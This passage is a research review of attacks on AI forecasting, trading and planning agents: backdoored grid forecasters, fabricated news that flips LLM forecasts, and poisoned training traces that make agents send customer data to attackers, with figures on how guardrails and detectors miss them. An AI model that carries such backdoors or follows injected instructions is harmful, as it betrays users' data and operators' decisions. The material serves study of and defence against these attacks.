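GridTroj chooses the shape of the pattern by putting real stretches of historical data into the forecast and keeping the ones that would have caused the most expensive plans. It then adjusts their values slightly to raise the cost further, within physical limits such as no solar power at night. The pattern therefore looks like something that has happened before.

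The attacker then decides which input series to falsify. GridTroj adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that increases the damage most. The dataset had seven variables, and falsifying a fourth did no more damage than falsifying three. To place the trigger, the attacker trains a clean forecaster and inspects its attention weights, which show how much each part of the history influences the target period. Power data repeat daily, so several moments are often influential, and GridTroj puts a piece of the trigger at each. With three days of history, splitting the trigger into three pieces raised the average gap between the resulting plan and the best one from 0.235 to 0.278.

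### Training the backdoor

Half of GridTroj's poisoned examples are days whose true outcome already resembled the harmful pattern, and the other half are days that differed from it most. GridTroj measures this resemblance by the effect on the planner. BadTime mixes its examples in a similar way but compares the numerical values instead.

GridTroj's trigger generator is a graph network like BackTime's, with an extra input that marks when in the day the false pattern should appear. Liu and colleagues had already separated the trigger from the pattern in this way. Training alternates between the forecaster and the generator, as in BackTime, but GridTroj gives slightly more weight to the poisoned examples that the forecaster still gets wrong.

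A forecaster rarely reproduces the target pattern exactly, and some deviations spoil the attack more than others. If the aim is to leave a battery empty before the evening peak, for example, an error at noon may not matter. GridTroj therefore trains a small neural network to estimate how much damage the attacker loses when the forecast deviates from the pattern in a given way. The generator minimises:

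> error on clean data + β₁ · distance from the pattern + β₂ · estimated loss of damage + β₃ · visibility of the trigger

The β's are weights. The third term applies only in the last quarter of training, because that gave the best results. Its weight stays at 0.1 because larger values sometimes made training unstable.

### How much worse the plans became

Chen, Xie and colleagues tested three planning tasks. Voltage control sets equipment to reduce power losses and keep voltages within limits. Economic dispatch minimises the daily cost of running the network, with batteries and prices that vary by the hour. The coordinated task combines the two and adds electric vehicle charging. They ran each task on four standard test networks with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses (connection points), using 200 scenarios for each combination. The planner made its decisions from the forecast, and the simulation carried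 them out on the true data.

The table gives the average gap, which is the regret as a fraction of the best plan's cost. A gap of 0.185 means the plan cost 18.5% more than the best one. The three attacks and the clean model all used a PatchTST forecaster.

| Task | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 | 0.462 | 0.599 | 0.873 |
| Economic dispatch | 0.013 | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.185 |
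| Coordinated task | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.199 | 0.278 |

GridTroj did the most damage in all three tasks, but attacks that ignore the planner also did a lot. In economic dispatch, BackTime's hand-picked pattern raised the gap by 0.120 over the clean model, about 70% of GridTroj's 0.172. In voltage control, it had less than half of GridTroj's effect. The figure of 0.873 for voltage control comes from an objective that adds penalties for bad voltages to power losses, so it doesn't measure money. The share of voltages outside the permitted range rose from 0.12% to 0.80%.

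Dividing the damage by the change in the forecast shows more directly how planning loss differs from forecast error. In voltage control, this ratio was 5.17 for GridTroj and 2.64 for BackTime, so the same amount of distortion did about twice as much harm with GridTroj. In economic dispatch, the gap was smaller, with 1.09 for GridTroj and 0.83 for BackTime.

Most of GridTroj's advantage over BackTime comes from the search for the pattern. Replacing the search with a simple hand-picked target reduced the gap in voltage control from 0.873 to 0.522, close to BackTime's 0.462. Timing mattered more than any other single choice. When the false pattern came at the start of the forecast, as in BackTime, the gap was 0.677.

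Chen, Xie and colleagues also compared GridTroj with the older cost-oriented poisoning, which reached a gap of only 0.335 in voltage control. That comparison is less informative because it doesn't separate the quality of the attack from the quality of the model. The older method ran on a linear forecaster, which was much less accurate even on clean data.

GridTroj itself changed the accuracy on clean inputs only a little. On the 33-bus network, the squared error rose from 0.046 to 0.050.

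### An evening on the 33-bus network

*Mind the Intention* includes a case study of the coordinated task on the 33-bus network, where the attack degraded this task most (an average gap of 0.403, against 0.052 for the clean model). The trigger made the forecaster predict too much solar power. The planner relied on this forecast, so the batteries did not charge enough in advance. When many vehicles began fast charging in the evening, the network ran short of energy, had to buy power at peak prices, and reduced or interrupted much of the charging.

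The planner made two other decisions identically under either forecast. It chose the same settings for the transformer that regulates the network's voltage, and it switched the same capacitor banks in and out. The transformer stayed at or near its highest setting for most of the day in both cases. This matches the geometry that Kortmann and Cramer describe, in which a false forecast does harm only where it changes the best choice.

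The harm also depends on when the operator has to commit to a plan. In these simulations, the operator uses the forecast to fix the vehicle-charging plan and all on-or-off decisions the day before. If the operator can still cut back vehicle charging during the evening, the attack costs money and annoys drivers. When Chen, Xie and colleagues simulated an operator who can't, the solver found no feasible way to run the network. They take this as a sign of severe security failures, but the simulation doesn't show what would happen on a real grid, where protective equipment and human operators would respond.

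### Whether the triggers look abnormal

Chen, Xie and colleagues trained two anomaly detectors, USAD and FCVAE, on clean data and then ran them on the poisoned data. The table gives each detector's AUC, where 0.5 again means chance.

| Attack | USAD | FCVAE |
|---|---|---|
| GridTroj | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| BadTime | 0.523 | 0.606 |
| BackTime | 0.660 | 0.728 |
| Older cost-oriented poisoning | 0.782 | 0.821 |

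Neither detector, USAD or FCVAE, could tell GridTroj's data from clean data. USAD did hardly better on BadTime, so the claim that GridTroj is stealthier than every earlier attack depends largely on the FCVAE results. Simple physical checks did distinguish GridTroj from BackTime and BadTime, which sometimes produced solar output at night or wind power that didn't match the wind speed. GridTroj almost never did, because its design includes physical limits. Operators could therefore catch the cruder attacks with a few such checks.

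These detectors look for unusual readings. Chen, Xie and colleagues did not test defences that intervene during training, such as TimeGuard, and it is hard to predict how well TimeGuard would work against GridTroj. GridTroj moves the false pattern away from the start of the forecast, which may weaken TimeGuard's test for windows that resemble each other at the start. But GridTroj also reuses one pattern across many examples, and the test relies on that repetition.

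### What the attacker has to know

Chen, Xie and colleagues call their setting black-box. The attacker can see the inputs and outputs of the forecaster and the planner, but not the forecaster's architecture, weights or training details. The term describes what the attacker knows about the forecaster and leaves out most of the access the method uses.

The attacker must insert both triggers and false outcomes into the training data, and later falsify live readings of up to three variables. Getting enough access to the planner is harder. GridTroj repeatedly evaluates the planner's objective for each candidate segment, stretches of the historical record, and the examples that train the damage estimator. A real operator may run the day-ahead plan only once a day and would notice repeated invented forecasts. The attacker would therefore probably need a private copy of the planner, including the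 network layout, battery locations, prices and penalties. This makes it at least a gray-box attack by the usual scale.

In describing who might attack, the paper assumes that separate vendors manage the data streams or forecasting models and can't see each other's data. A compromised vendor would know its own forecaster well but almost nothing about the operator's planner, and GridTroj requires nearly the reverse. An insider at the network operator, or a contractor who maintains the planning software, would be better placed to carry out the attack.

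It is also unclear how well the attack works on a forecaster that the attacker has never seen. GridTroj trains its trigger generator and a forecaster together. This worked with every forecasting architecture that Chen, Xie and colleagues tried, but in none of the published tests does a victim take the poisoned data and independently train a model unknown to the attacker. GridTroj's triggers may transfer less easily than BackTime's did, because GridTroj places them according to the attention weights of the attacker's own model.

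The attacker may not need this much precision. BackTime's hand-picked pattern required no access to the planner, yet it raised the cost of economic dispatch 13% above that of the best plan. Anyone who knows that a network stores solar power for the evening can guess that an overestimate will hurt more than an underestimate.

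## How far can fabricated news move an agent's forecast?

The attacks on numerical forecasters required write access to an archive, and usually to live readings. A forecaster that reads the news is easier to attack, because anyone can publish an article and wait for a search system to retrieve it.

### From a question to a probability

Lu and Zhang attacked forecasters of a common design, which Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 and which comes close to the accuracy of the crowd on prediction markets. Suppose the question is whether Tether, a company that issues a digital currency, will be insolvent in 2025. The forecaster answers in six steps:

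1. A language model writes five search queries about the question.
2. A search system converts the queries, the question and the articles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the 20 closest articles.
3. The language model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the forecaster drops the articles with low ratings.
4. The model summarises each remaining article in a few bullet points.
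5. The model reads the summaries, weighs reasons for yes and for no, and gives a probability. It does this five times, because its answers vary at random.
6. The forecaster reports the median, or middle value. If the five answers are 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40, it reports 0.15.

No step checks whether an article is true. The rating step comes closest to a filter, but it scores only relevance, and someone who fabricates an article can make it as relevant as they like.

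### One, five and ten false articles

Lu and Zhang used 500 questions with known outcomes from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. About two thirds came from the prediction market Polymarket. The forecasters searched 17.4 million news articles from about 10,600 publishers, but could see only those that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. Lu and Zhang relied on the crawler's dates because the articles' own dates ran from 1995 to 2029, and a misdated article could have revealed the outcome.

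The study used three forecasters built on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The basic and cautious versions both used Qwen2.5-7B. The basic version kept up to ten articles with a relevance rating of at least 4. The cautious version kept up to five with a rating of at least 5, and was instructed to rely on base rates (how often events of this kind happen) and to distrust speculative or single-source reports. The third forecaster had the same setup as the basic one but used Hermes-3, from a different model family.

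For each question, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote fake news stories that supported one answer without mentioning the question. Lu and Zhang added the stories to their own copy of the archive and published nothing. They didn't tune the stories to the search system, but it still returned 84% of them. The fake stories averaged 5.8 for relevance, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles. This isn't surprising, since the fake stories were written only to answer the question, while real journalists write about whatever happened.

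When the attacker pushed the basic forecaster towards yes, one fake article flipped 56% of the eligible forecasts, three flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. The average forecast rose by 0.13 with one article and by 0.27 with ten. With five articles per question, forecasts rose by 0.26 if a fake article ranked first in the search results, but by only 0.08 if the highest-ranked one was seventh or lower.

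These rates include flips that the false content didn't cause. About 12% of the basic forecaster's eligible forecasts flipped from no to yes by chance alone, and 30% flipped with the five balanced placebo articles. Lu and Zhang ran no placebo test with only one article. The false content of one fake story accounts for about 44 of the 56 percentage points if one balanced article did nothing beyond chance, and about 26 if it did as much as five.

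The comparison is cleaner with five articles. The table shows how far the average forecast moved towards the attacker's goal, and the flip rate, each before and after subtracting the placebo's effect.

| Forecaster and direction | Shift | Net shift | Flip rate | Net flip rate (points) | Brier score, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, towards yes | 0.215 | 0.179 | 74% | 44 | 0.250 → 0.451 |
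| Basic, towards no | 0.097 | 0.133 | 62% | 45 | 0.250 → 0.217 |
| Cautious, towards yes | 0.290 | 0.221 | 77% | 54 | 0.184 → 0.432 |
| Cautious, towards no | 0.077 | 0.147 | 65% | 41 | 0.184 → 0.177 |
| Hermes, towards yes | 0.157 | 0.127 | 76% | 45 | 0.226 → 0.367 |

The net shift towards no is larger than the raw one because even balanced articles pushed the forecasts up, and an attacker who wants a lower forecast has to overcome that push. Qwen wrote the articles that Hermes read, so the Hermes result shows that the attack carries over between models.

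### Publisher names and stricter filters

Lu and Zhang labeled the same articles with three kinds of publisher. Forecasts rose by 0.215 with major news agencies, 0.212 with obscure websites, and 0.214 with the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. The forecaster never took the publisher into account in its written reasoning. One likely cause is the summary step, whose instructions call for facts and figures relevant to the question but not for the publisher's name.

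Stricter filtering made the attack slightly more effective. The fake stories had higher relevance ratings than the real ones, so when the cautious forecaster required a higher rating, it mostly discarded genuine news. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it could keep were fake, compared with 4.1 of ten for the basic version. Its flip rate was three points higher, which is within the margin of error, but its net shift was larger by more than the margin of error (0.221 against 0.179). The two versions also had different instructions, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. The warning about single-source reports didn't help much, perhaps because the five fake stories seemed to come from separate sources.

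### The Tether question

Without fake articles in the archive, the basic forecaster's answer to the Tether question was 0.15, and the prediction market's probability was 0.09. With five fake articles, the forecaster answered 0.95. Tether did not become insolvent, so the Brier score for this question went from (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225 to (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, about forty times worse.

One of the fake stories reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy. If that were true, 0.95 would be a sensible forecast, so the forecaster's mistake was accepting the story as true. The story gave some reason for doubt, since it quoted an analyst called Jane Doe from "XYZ Investment Bank". But in its reasoning, the forecaster treated the fake reports as confirmed developments and explicitly set the base rate aside.

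The attack could also turn a correct forecast into a wrong one. The forecaster gave a 0.95 probability that director Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune*, which turned out to be true, but fake articles lowered this to 0.15. Both cases are among the largest shifts in the study, and the average shift was much smaller.

### Three defences and how they fail

Lu and Zhang first tried an allow-list that admitted only articles from the 2,000 most common publishers in the archive. Against fake articles from unknown websites, it cut the flip rate from 74% to 14%, about the rate expected by chance, and did not change clean accuracy. But the list relied on the publisher's name attached to each article, so when the fake articles carried the names of listed outlets, the flip rate rose to 77%.

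This bypass may be harder in practice than in the experiment, where Lu and Zhang changed a field in their own data. A crawler on the live web has the domain of each page it fetches, so an attacker would have to get the story onto a listed site, for example through a press-release service whose text other outlets republish. Lu and Zhang recommend sources whose identity can be verified, such as digitally signed news feeds.

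The second defence makes a separate forecast from each article, adds one made without any news, and reports the median. Suppose the forecaster keeps six articles and so produces seven forecasts, here in ascending order:

> One false article: 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, **0.15**, 0.18, 0.20, 0.90
>
> Five false articles: 0.12, 0.15, 0.80, **0.85**, 0.88, 0.90, 0.95

The median of the seven forecasts is the fourth value in order of size. In the top row, the forecast from the false article could rise from 0.90 to 0.99 and the median would stay at 0.15, whereas the mean is already 0.26. In the bottom row, only two forecasts are free of false news, so the fourth value has to come from a false article. An attacker needs to control four of the seven forecasts to control the median.

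The results followed this arithmetic fairly well. The flip rate was 18% with one fake article, not far above chance, and 52% with five, down from 74% without the defence. The rate didn't reach 100%, presumably because the search missed some of the fakes and a single article doesn't always push a forecast past 0.5. The defence also improved the clean Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, so it may be worth using even where nobody expects an attack.

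The third defence is the perplexity filter. When Lu and Zhang made the generator's word choice more random to evade it, the articles that got through still flipped 67% of eligible forecasts.

### How good were these forecasters without an attack?

The forecasts were poor. The best Brier score with news retrieval was 0.184, where lower is better. Always answering 0.15, the share of questions that resolved to yes, would have scored 0.127, and the prediction markets scored 0.074. The Qwen model scored 0.159 without any news, so reading genuine articles made it worse. Its average forecast rose from 0.20 with no articles to 0.46 with three to five, regardless of what the articles were about.

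A forecaster so easily swayed by real news is also easy to sway with fake news, especially towards yes. The attacks should therefore be compared with the placebo, which flipped between 17% and 32% of eligible forecasts, depending on the forecaster and the direction. The attacks towards no are better evidence that the articles' content had an effect, because they worked against the model's bias towards yes. They are also the ones that improved the Brier score.

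On Polymarket questions, five articles flipped 74% of the basic forecaster's eligible forecasts towards yes. The figure was 58% on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which have longer horizons and more detailed rules for deciding the outcome, but the sample included only 57 of these.

### Larger models and systems in commercial use

Lu and Zhang concede that larger models may be more sceptical. The earliest evidence on this comes from FutureX, which *ForeDreamer* (2026) describes as a live benchmark that collects agents' predictions before events resolve and scores them afterwards. In five scenarios, its developers put a link to a fake news site in the prompt for deep-research agents, which search the web at length before answering. Lu and Zhang take these cases as a sign that even the strongest agents can be misled. But the agents didn't have to find the site themselves, and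 five cases are too few to show how often they would find such a site or believe it.

Zhang and Stadie ran a much larger test in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, with five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They added one fake article to each of 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets. As a control, they put a genuine article the system hadn't retrieved in the same position. On the market questions, the genuine article changed 17% of decisions and the fake one changed 52%. Fake articles reversed 88% of the forecasts they contradicted on politics and 51% on sports.

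Zhang and Stadie placed the article at the top of the model's input, so their rates can't be compared directly with Lu and Zhang's. The reversal rates were between 73% and 77% for all four models that answered the market questions, so these tests give no sign that newer models are harder to fool.

They then added the article to a news archive and let each system run its own searches. They compared a forecaster that searches once with rebuilt versions of two commercial systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok forecasting system. AIA uses ten agents, each with its own queries, and the Grok system averages eight independent forecasts. "Found" is the share of runs in which the search returned the fake article, and "reversed" is the share of opposing forecasts that changed sides.

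| System | Stocks: found / reversed | Sports: found / reversed | Politics: found / reversed | Economic releases: found / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 17% / 33% | 23% / 16% | 33% / 31% | 28% / 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88% / 33% | 88% / 22% | 98% / 63% | 89% / 46% |
| Grok system | 90% / 41% | 85% / 26% | 97% / 74% | 83% / 57% |

Searching widely helps the commercial designs forecast well, but it also meant that they almost always found the fake article. After finding it, they were somewhat less likely to follow it than the single-search forecaster was, because each agent read it among about 22 passages instead of five. On stocks, these two effects cancelled out for AIA. The single-search figure of 33% also includes a lot of noise, since about 20% of opposing stock forecasts reversed even when the fake article never appeared.

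These were reconstructions from published descriptions, and they searched archives of only about 2,900 to 4,500 passages. A fake article might be harder to find on the open web, although Lu and Zhang's forecasters found most of the fake articles planted among 17.4 million others. The two studies seem to disagree about whether adding more fake articles helps the attacker. Zhang and Stadie found that eight paraphrases of one article raised the chance of retrieval only from 21% to 28%, whereas in Lu and Zhang's experiment each extra article helped. This is probably because Lu and Zhang's articles were more varied, since they were written in several journalistic formats. When Zhang and Stadie reported the same invented event from four different angles, the chance of retrieval rose from 25% to 59%.

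When asked about each passage separately, the models flagged 98% of the fake articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones, because real news from after a model's training ended is as absent from its training data as invented news. When the question stated that exactly one of five passages was fake, which a real forecaster wouldn't be told, the models identified the fake 94% of the time.

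AIA has a supervisor that reads the ten agents' forecasts and can run further searches. In 29% of attacked runs, it noted that only one report described the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But the system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor's confidence is high, and doubt about a source lowers that confidence. When the system searched for itself, the supervisor overruled the agents in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those 15 it moved the forecast towards the fake article.

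Zhang and Stadie also tried publishing two fake articles that contradicted each other, expecting the forecaster to become unsure. Instead, it gave a confident forecast in favour of whichever article it weighed more heavily. An attacker could still use this to make a forecaster unreliable, but couldn't choose which way the forecast moves.

Their results on defences agree with Lu and Zhang's. Taking the median forecast across separate parts of the archive stopped a single fake article, as did using a model to judge each passage and remove suspicious ones, but each defence was easy to bypass. Combined, the two defences withstood four fake articles but failed against sixteen. They also discarded 39% of the genuine news, changed 29% of decisions on days without an attack, and needed 48 model calls where the simple forecaster needed one. A system that searches the open web can't use the median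 defence, because it doesn't control the index and so can't divide up the archive.

### From forecasts to trades

Studies of trading agents measure how much money false news costs them, though the amounts depend heavily on the market during the test period. In *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), agents with $5,000 each traded about 100 large US technology-heavy stocks on replayed data from one October. Prices were real, but the attackers replaced news and social media posts with invented crises and breakthroughs. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fake news. Its profit with fake news was about $316 lower than with genuine news, and also lower than with no news.

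Yan and colleagues also tested an agent that follows a fixed sequence of steps. It earned 5.83% with fake news, which they call close to its normal result. They give no figure for this agent with genuine news, but it earned only 0.9% to 1.0% without an attack in their other experiments, so the fake news may have helped. The agent kept its money spread over many stocks, which limits the damage any one story can do. The same agent lost 61% when it received false information about which shares it owned, so false news was far from the worst attack in the study.

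The attacker in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) alters real headlines in ways a human reader can't see, rather than inventing events. One method replaces letters in a company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet, so the software fails to connect the headline with the stock. The other hides a negative sentence in the web page's code. The target system combines a numerical price forecast with a language model's rating of how positive each headline is.

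Rizvani and colleagues attacked on only one day in a 14-month simulation. On average, the attack cut the system's total return by about 3.5%, so a gain of $10,000 would shrink to about $9,650. In the worst case, the annual return fell by 17.7 percentage points. The system stayed profitable, and its owners would probably not have noticed. Software can convert lookalike letters and strip out invisible text before the model reads a headline, but this would not stop an invented story.

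*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also tests small edits to real news, using 60 days of Bitcoin trading from 2023. Its program changes a figure, a cause or a date, checks that the result still resembles the original, and learns from the agent's reactions which edits work. It changed 16 of the agent's 60 daily decisions (26.67%), but the return fell only from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three rival methods changed between 9 and 13 decisions, and all raised the return, one to 52.73%.

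A changed decision is therefore a poor measure of financial harm, at least over 60 days in one market. The main results also don't include a second clean run, so they don't show how many decisions would change by chance. AutoRedTrader has more access than someone who can only publish news, because it also rewrites the agent's instructions to make the agent overconfident or fearful of losses. Without those rewrites, the attack changed 14 decisions and the return rose to 39.36%.

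Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, study an attacker who can only post. Their agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, decides whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US stocks. Invented posts and misleading market data changed 62% of its decisions, while text that tried to override its instructions changed 14%. The agent never changed a decision in 150 repeated runs without an attack, so chance doesn't explain these changes. Two short posts, one reporting the overnight arrest of a chief executive, worked on every stock every time. The larger GPT-4o resisted the cruder attacks, but invented facts still changed 93% of its decisions, and GPT-5 did no better.

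Wang and Saxena found that one successful post had no effect once they removed cues such as a named source or the word "BREAKING". Lu and Zhang's finding that publisher labels make no difference does not necessarily contradict this, because they changed only the label, and the articles were full of quotations and figures that made them look credible. A 30-word post has little besides cues like a named source to make it look credible.

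The effect also depended on what the agent already planned to do, as it did for the industrial plants. Fake technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% when it was about to buy, because the genuine indicators already supported buying.

Few of these agents had any way to check a story. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested a partial check by also giving the agent a summary of recent price movements and of what followed similar periods in the past. With this check, AutoRedTrader changed 11 decisions instead of 16. The share of false items in the news the agent retrieved also fell from 69% to 42%, so part of the improvement may come from the agent reading less false news. An agent can use past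 prices to detect a made-up price trend, but not to disprove a report that a chief executive was arrested last night.

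## Can the language model that does the planning be poisoned in training?

In the attacks described so far, someone corrupted a forecast or the news, and a sound planner then acted on it. An attacker can also corrupt the language model that does the planning. The agent will then take a step that the attacker chose, even if every forecast, price and note it receives is true.

### How an agent learns from recordings

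Developers often turn a language model into an agent by training it on traces, which are recordings of a person or another agent doing tasks. A trace of T steps is a sequence of pairs:

> (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T)

Each o is an observation, such as a web page or a tool's reply, and each a is the action that followed. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make each recorded action, whether good or bad, more probable after the observations that preceded it.

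Suppose the warehouse's purchasing agent trains on traces in which it reads price lists and orders power. The attacker adds a harmless-looking line about handling fees to some of the price lists and changes the next action in those traces to an order from one supplier. After training on enough of these traces, the agent buys from that supplier whenever it sees the line, and otherwise shops around as before.

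The trigger can be something the agent encounters during a task, not just something the user types. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the example of a particular file in a directory that the agent opens, and points out that the malicious action can come at any step of the task. A developer who tests the agent on typical requests may therefore never activate the backdoor.

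### A hundred altered recordings

The most detailed test comes from Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*. They trained small open models on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent uses software tools to handle customer-service requests, mainly for an online shop. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The attacker wants the agent to send private information to an outside server.

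In one altered τ-Bench trace, the agent looks up a customer and gets a reply containing the trigger, a routine privacy notice with a reference number. The agent next sends the customer's name, address and payment details to the attacker, then completes the customer's order change as usual.

Boisvert and colleagues mixed different numbers of such examples into about 4,000 clean ones for τ-Bench and 45,000 for WebArena. They measured attack success as the share of tasks in which the agent sent data to the attacker's server when the trigger was present.

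| Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 97.1% |
| τ-Bench | 200 | 99.7% |
| WebArena | 225 | Just above 0% |
| WebArena | 454 | 99.1% |

The jump between 80 and 100 examples is abrupt, so the exact threshold probably depends on the training settings. The agents never leaked anything without the trigger. Larger models were no safer, as 200 examples also produced 99.7% attack success in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model, with 3 billion, leaked in only 47% of tasks.

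Boisvert and colleagues say that the poisoned agents do ordinary tasks as well as clean ones. Their WebArena results support this, with success rates of 17.1% for poisoned agents and 17.5% for clean ones. But on τ-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 35.4% of tasks after training with 200 poisoned examples and 41.7% after clean training, a gap that might be due to chance. Most developers would have no clean model to compare it with. They would see that success had risen from 22.6% before fine-tuning to 35.4% and conclude that the data was good.

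The leak is easy to hide because it doesn't interfere with the task. When Boisvert and colleagues instead trained a web agent to go to the attacker's website, the attack worked in 69% of cases, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. The attack's success also depends on the wording of the trigger. At a poison rate of 5%, a passage of ordinary prose about web accessibility worked 98.2% of the time, compared with only 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length.

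### A base model that already has a backdoor

An attacker can also publish a poisoned model and let developers fine-tune it on their own clean data. To simulate this, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned models with a strong backdoor on clean examples. On τ-Bench, they used up to 5,000 examples from airline customer service and general tool use, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%. On WebArena, they used a clean version of the dataset that had been poisoned, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

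These backdoors started out unusually strong because half of the training examples on τ-Bench and a quarter of those on WebArena were poisoned. A backdoor created with only 100 poisoned examples might fade sooner.

A weaker backdoor, from 200 poisoned examples, did survive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. After three passes over 200 clean τ-Bench tasks, ordinary success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success was still 99.6%. Boisvert and colleagues explain that a reward for completing the task doesn't penalise a leak along the way. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the trigger never appeared during the training, so there would have been no leaks for a different reward to penalise.

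### A web page that corrupts the recordings

The third route requires no access to the dataset or the model. Many developers now collect traces automatically by having a strong "teacher" model use websites and tools, then train a cheaper "student" model on those traces. An attacker who controls one of those websites can hide a prompt injection in it. The teacher follows the injected instructions, the software records its actions, and the student learns to do the same.

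On WebArena, other language models first checked the recordings in two steps, writing a goal for each one and discarding those that didn't make sense. The training set of about 54,000 examples still included 1,242 poisoned ones, and the trained student followed the injection in 91.7% of tasks. On τ-Bench, where a compromised logging tool carried the injection, training on 200 poisoned examples led the student to follow it in 100% of tasks.

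This attack requires the injected text to appear again when the agent is in use, so it looks like ordinary prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues therefore tested the same text on the students before fine-tuning, and it worked in 17% of cases on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Training on the recordings clearly made the students more likely to follow the injected text, but a student trained on clean recordings would have been a better comparison, because any fine-tuning that makes a model better at using tools might also make it better at carrying out injected commands. The attacker can use the same page to poison the recordings when the teacher visits and to trigger the backdoor when the finished agent visits later.

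### What the safeguards caught

Boisvert and colleagues checked the training data with four guardrail models, which are language models that flag harmful content. On the directly altered traces, none caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which had the highest detection rate on τ-Bench, also flagged 52% of the clean examples, mostly because customer-service records contain many addresses and card numbers. Two guardrails that monitored the finished agent as it ran did little better. With them in place, the agents trained on corrupted recordings still leaked data in 85% to 93% of WebArena tasks and in every τ-Bench task.

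AprielGuard did much better on the WebArena recordings that contained a prompt injection, catching 69% with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the 370 or so examples it missed would still be enough to compromise the model. That is plausible but untested. In their experiments with a different trigger, 225 examples barely worked and 454 worked almost every time.

They attribute the failures to guardrails checking each step in isolation. Many businesses routinely make calls that send customer data to a server, so a guardrail can tell that such a call is out of place only by comparing it with the customer's request.

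### The number of poisoned documents barely grows with the model

Before fine-tuning, a language model is pretrained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of poisoning depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents rather than their share of this text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

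Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or fragments of words). They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this by perplexity and counted a rise of more than 50 as visible damage.

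The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The same number of documents likely worked on larger models because they learn more from each example, which offsets the documents' smaller share of the training text.

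The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. How often the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it hardly changed whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

Writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than making a biased plan. The model only has to recognise the trigger and produce random text, whatever the prompt. A biased plan has to suit the task, use actions that the software accepts, and look reasonable to whoever reads it. The model may also have to keep planning towards the same goal over many steps as the situation changes. Souly and colleagues name backdoors in agents as an open question and say that the number of poisoned documents needed might grow with the complexity of the behaviour.

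Boisvert and colleagues describe their result as extending this one to agents. They showed that a few hundred poisoned examples are enough, but they varied the number of poisoned examples within a dataset of fixed size. To show that the number needed stays constant, they would also have had to vary the amount of clean data.

Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. One of the backdoors made a model switch from English to German, and more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether backdoors survive assistant training in agents that write shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and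 reinforcement learning. It was stronger in larger models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the malicious command.

The attacker in that study controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text, roughly 600 times the share that was enough to make the 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish. The measure was also generous because it allowed 32 attempts at each prompt. The backdoor was much weaker when the attacker wrote the poisoned documents a different way. So a backdoor planted in pretraining can reach a finished agent, but nobody has yet shown this with only 250 documents.

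### Poisoning only the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them on examples that contain a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. The reasoning is a good place to hide poison because it is long, and even genuine reasoning contains many wrong turns. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tried altering only the reasoning.

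One of their questions, which itself acts as the trigger, asks for the last three digits of a factorial, such as 59! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 59). In the poisoned example, the reasoning starts correctly but breaks off with the claim that the problem is equivalent to one about Fibonacci numbers, which is then solved instead. The final answer is still correct for the factorial. Other examples lead from Fibonacci numbers to a third problem and from there to a fourth, so no single example contains the whole sequence.

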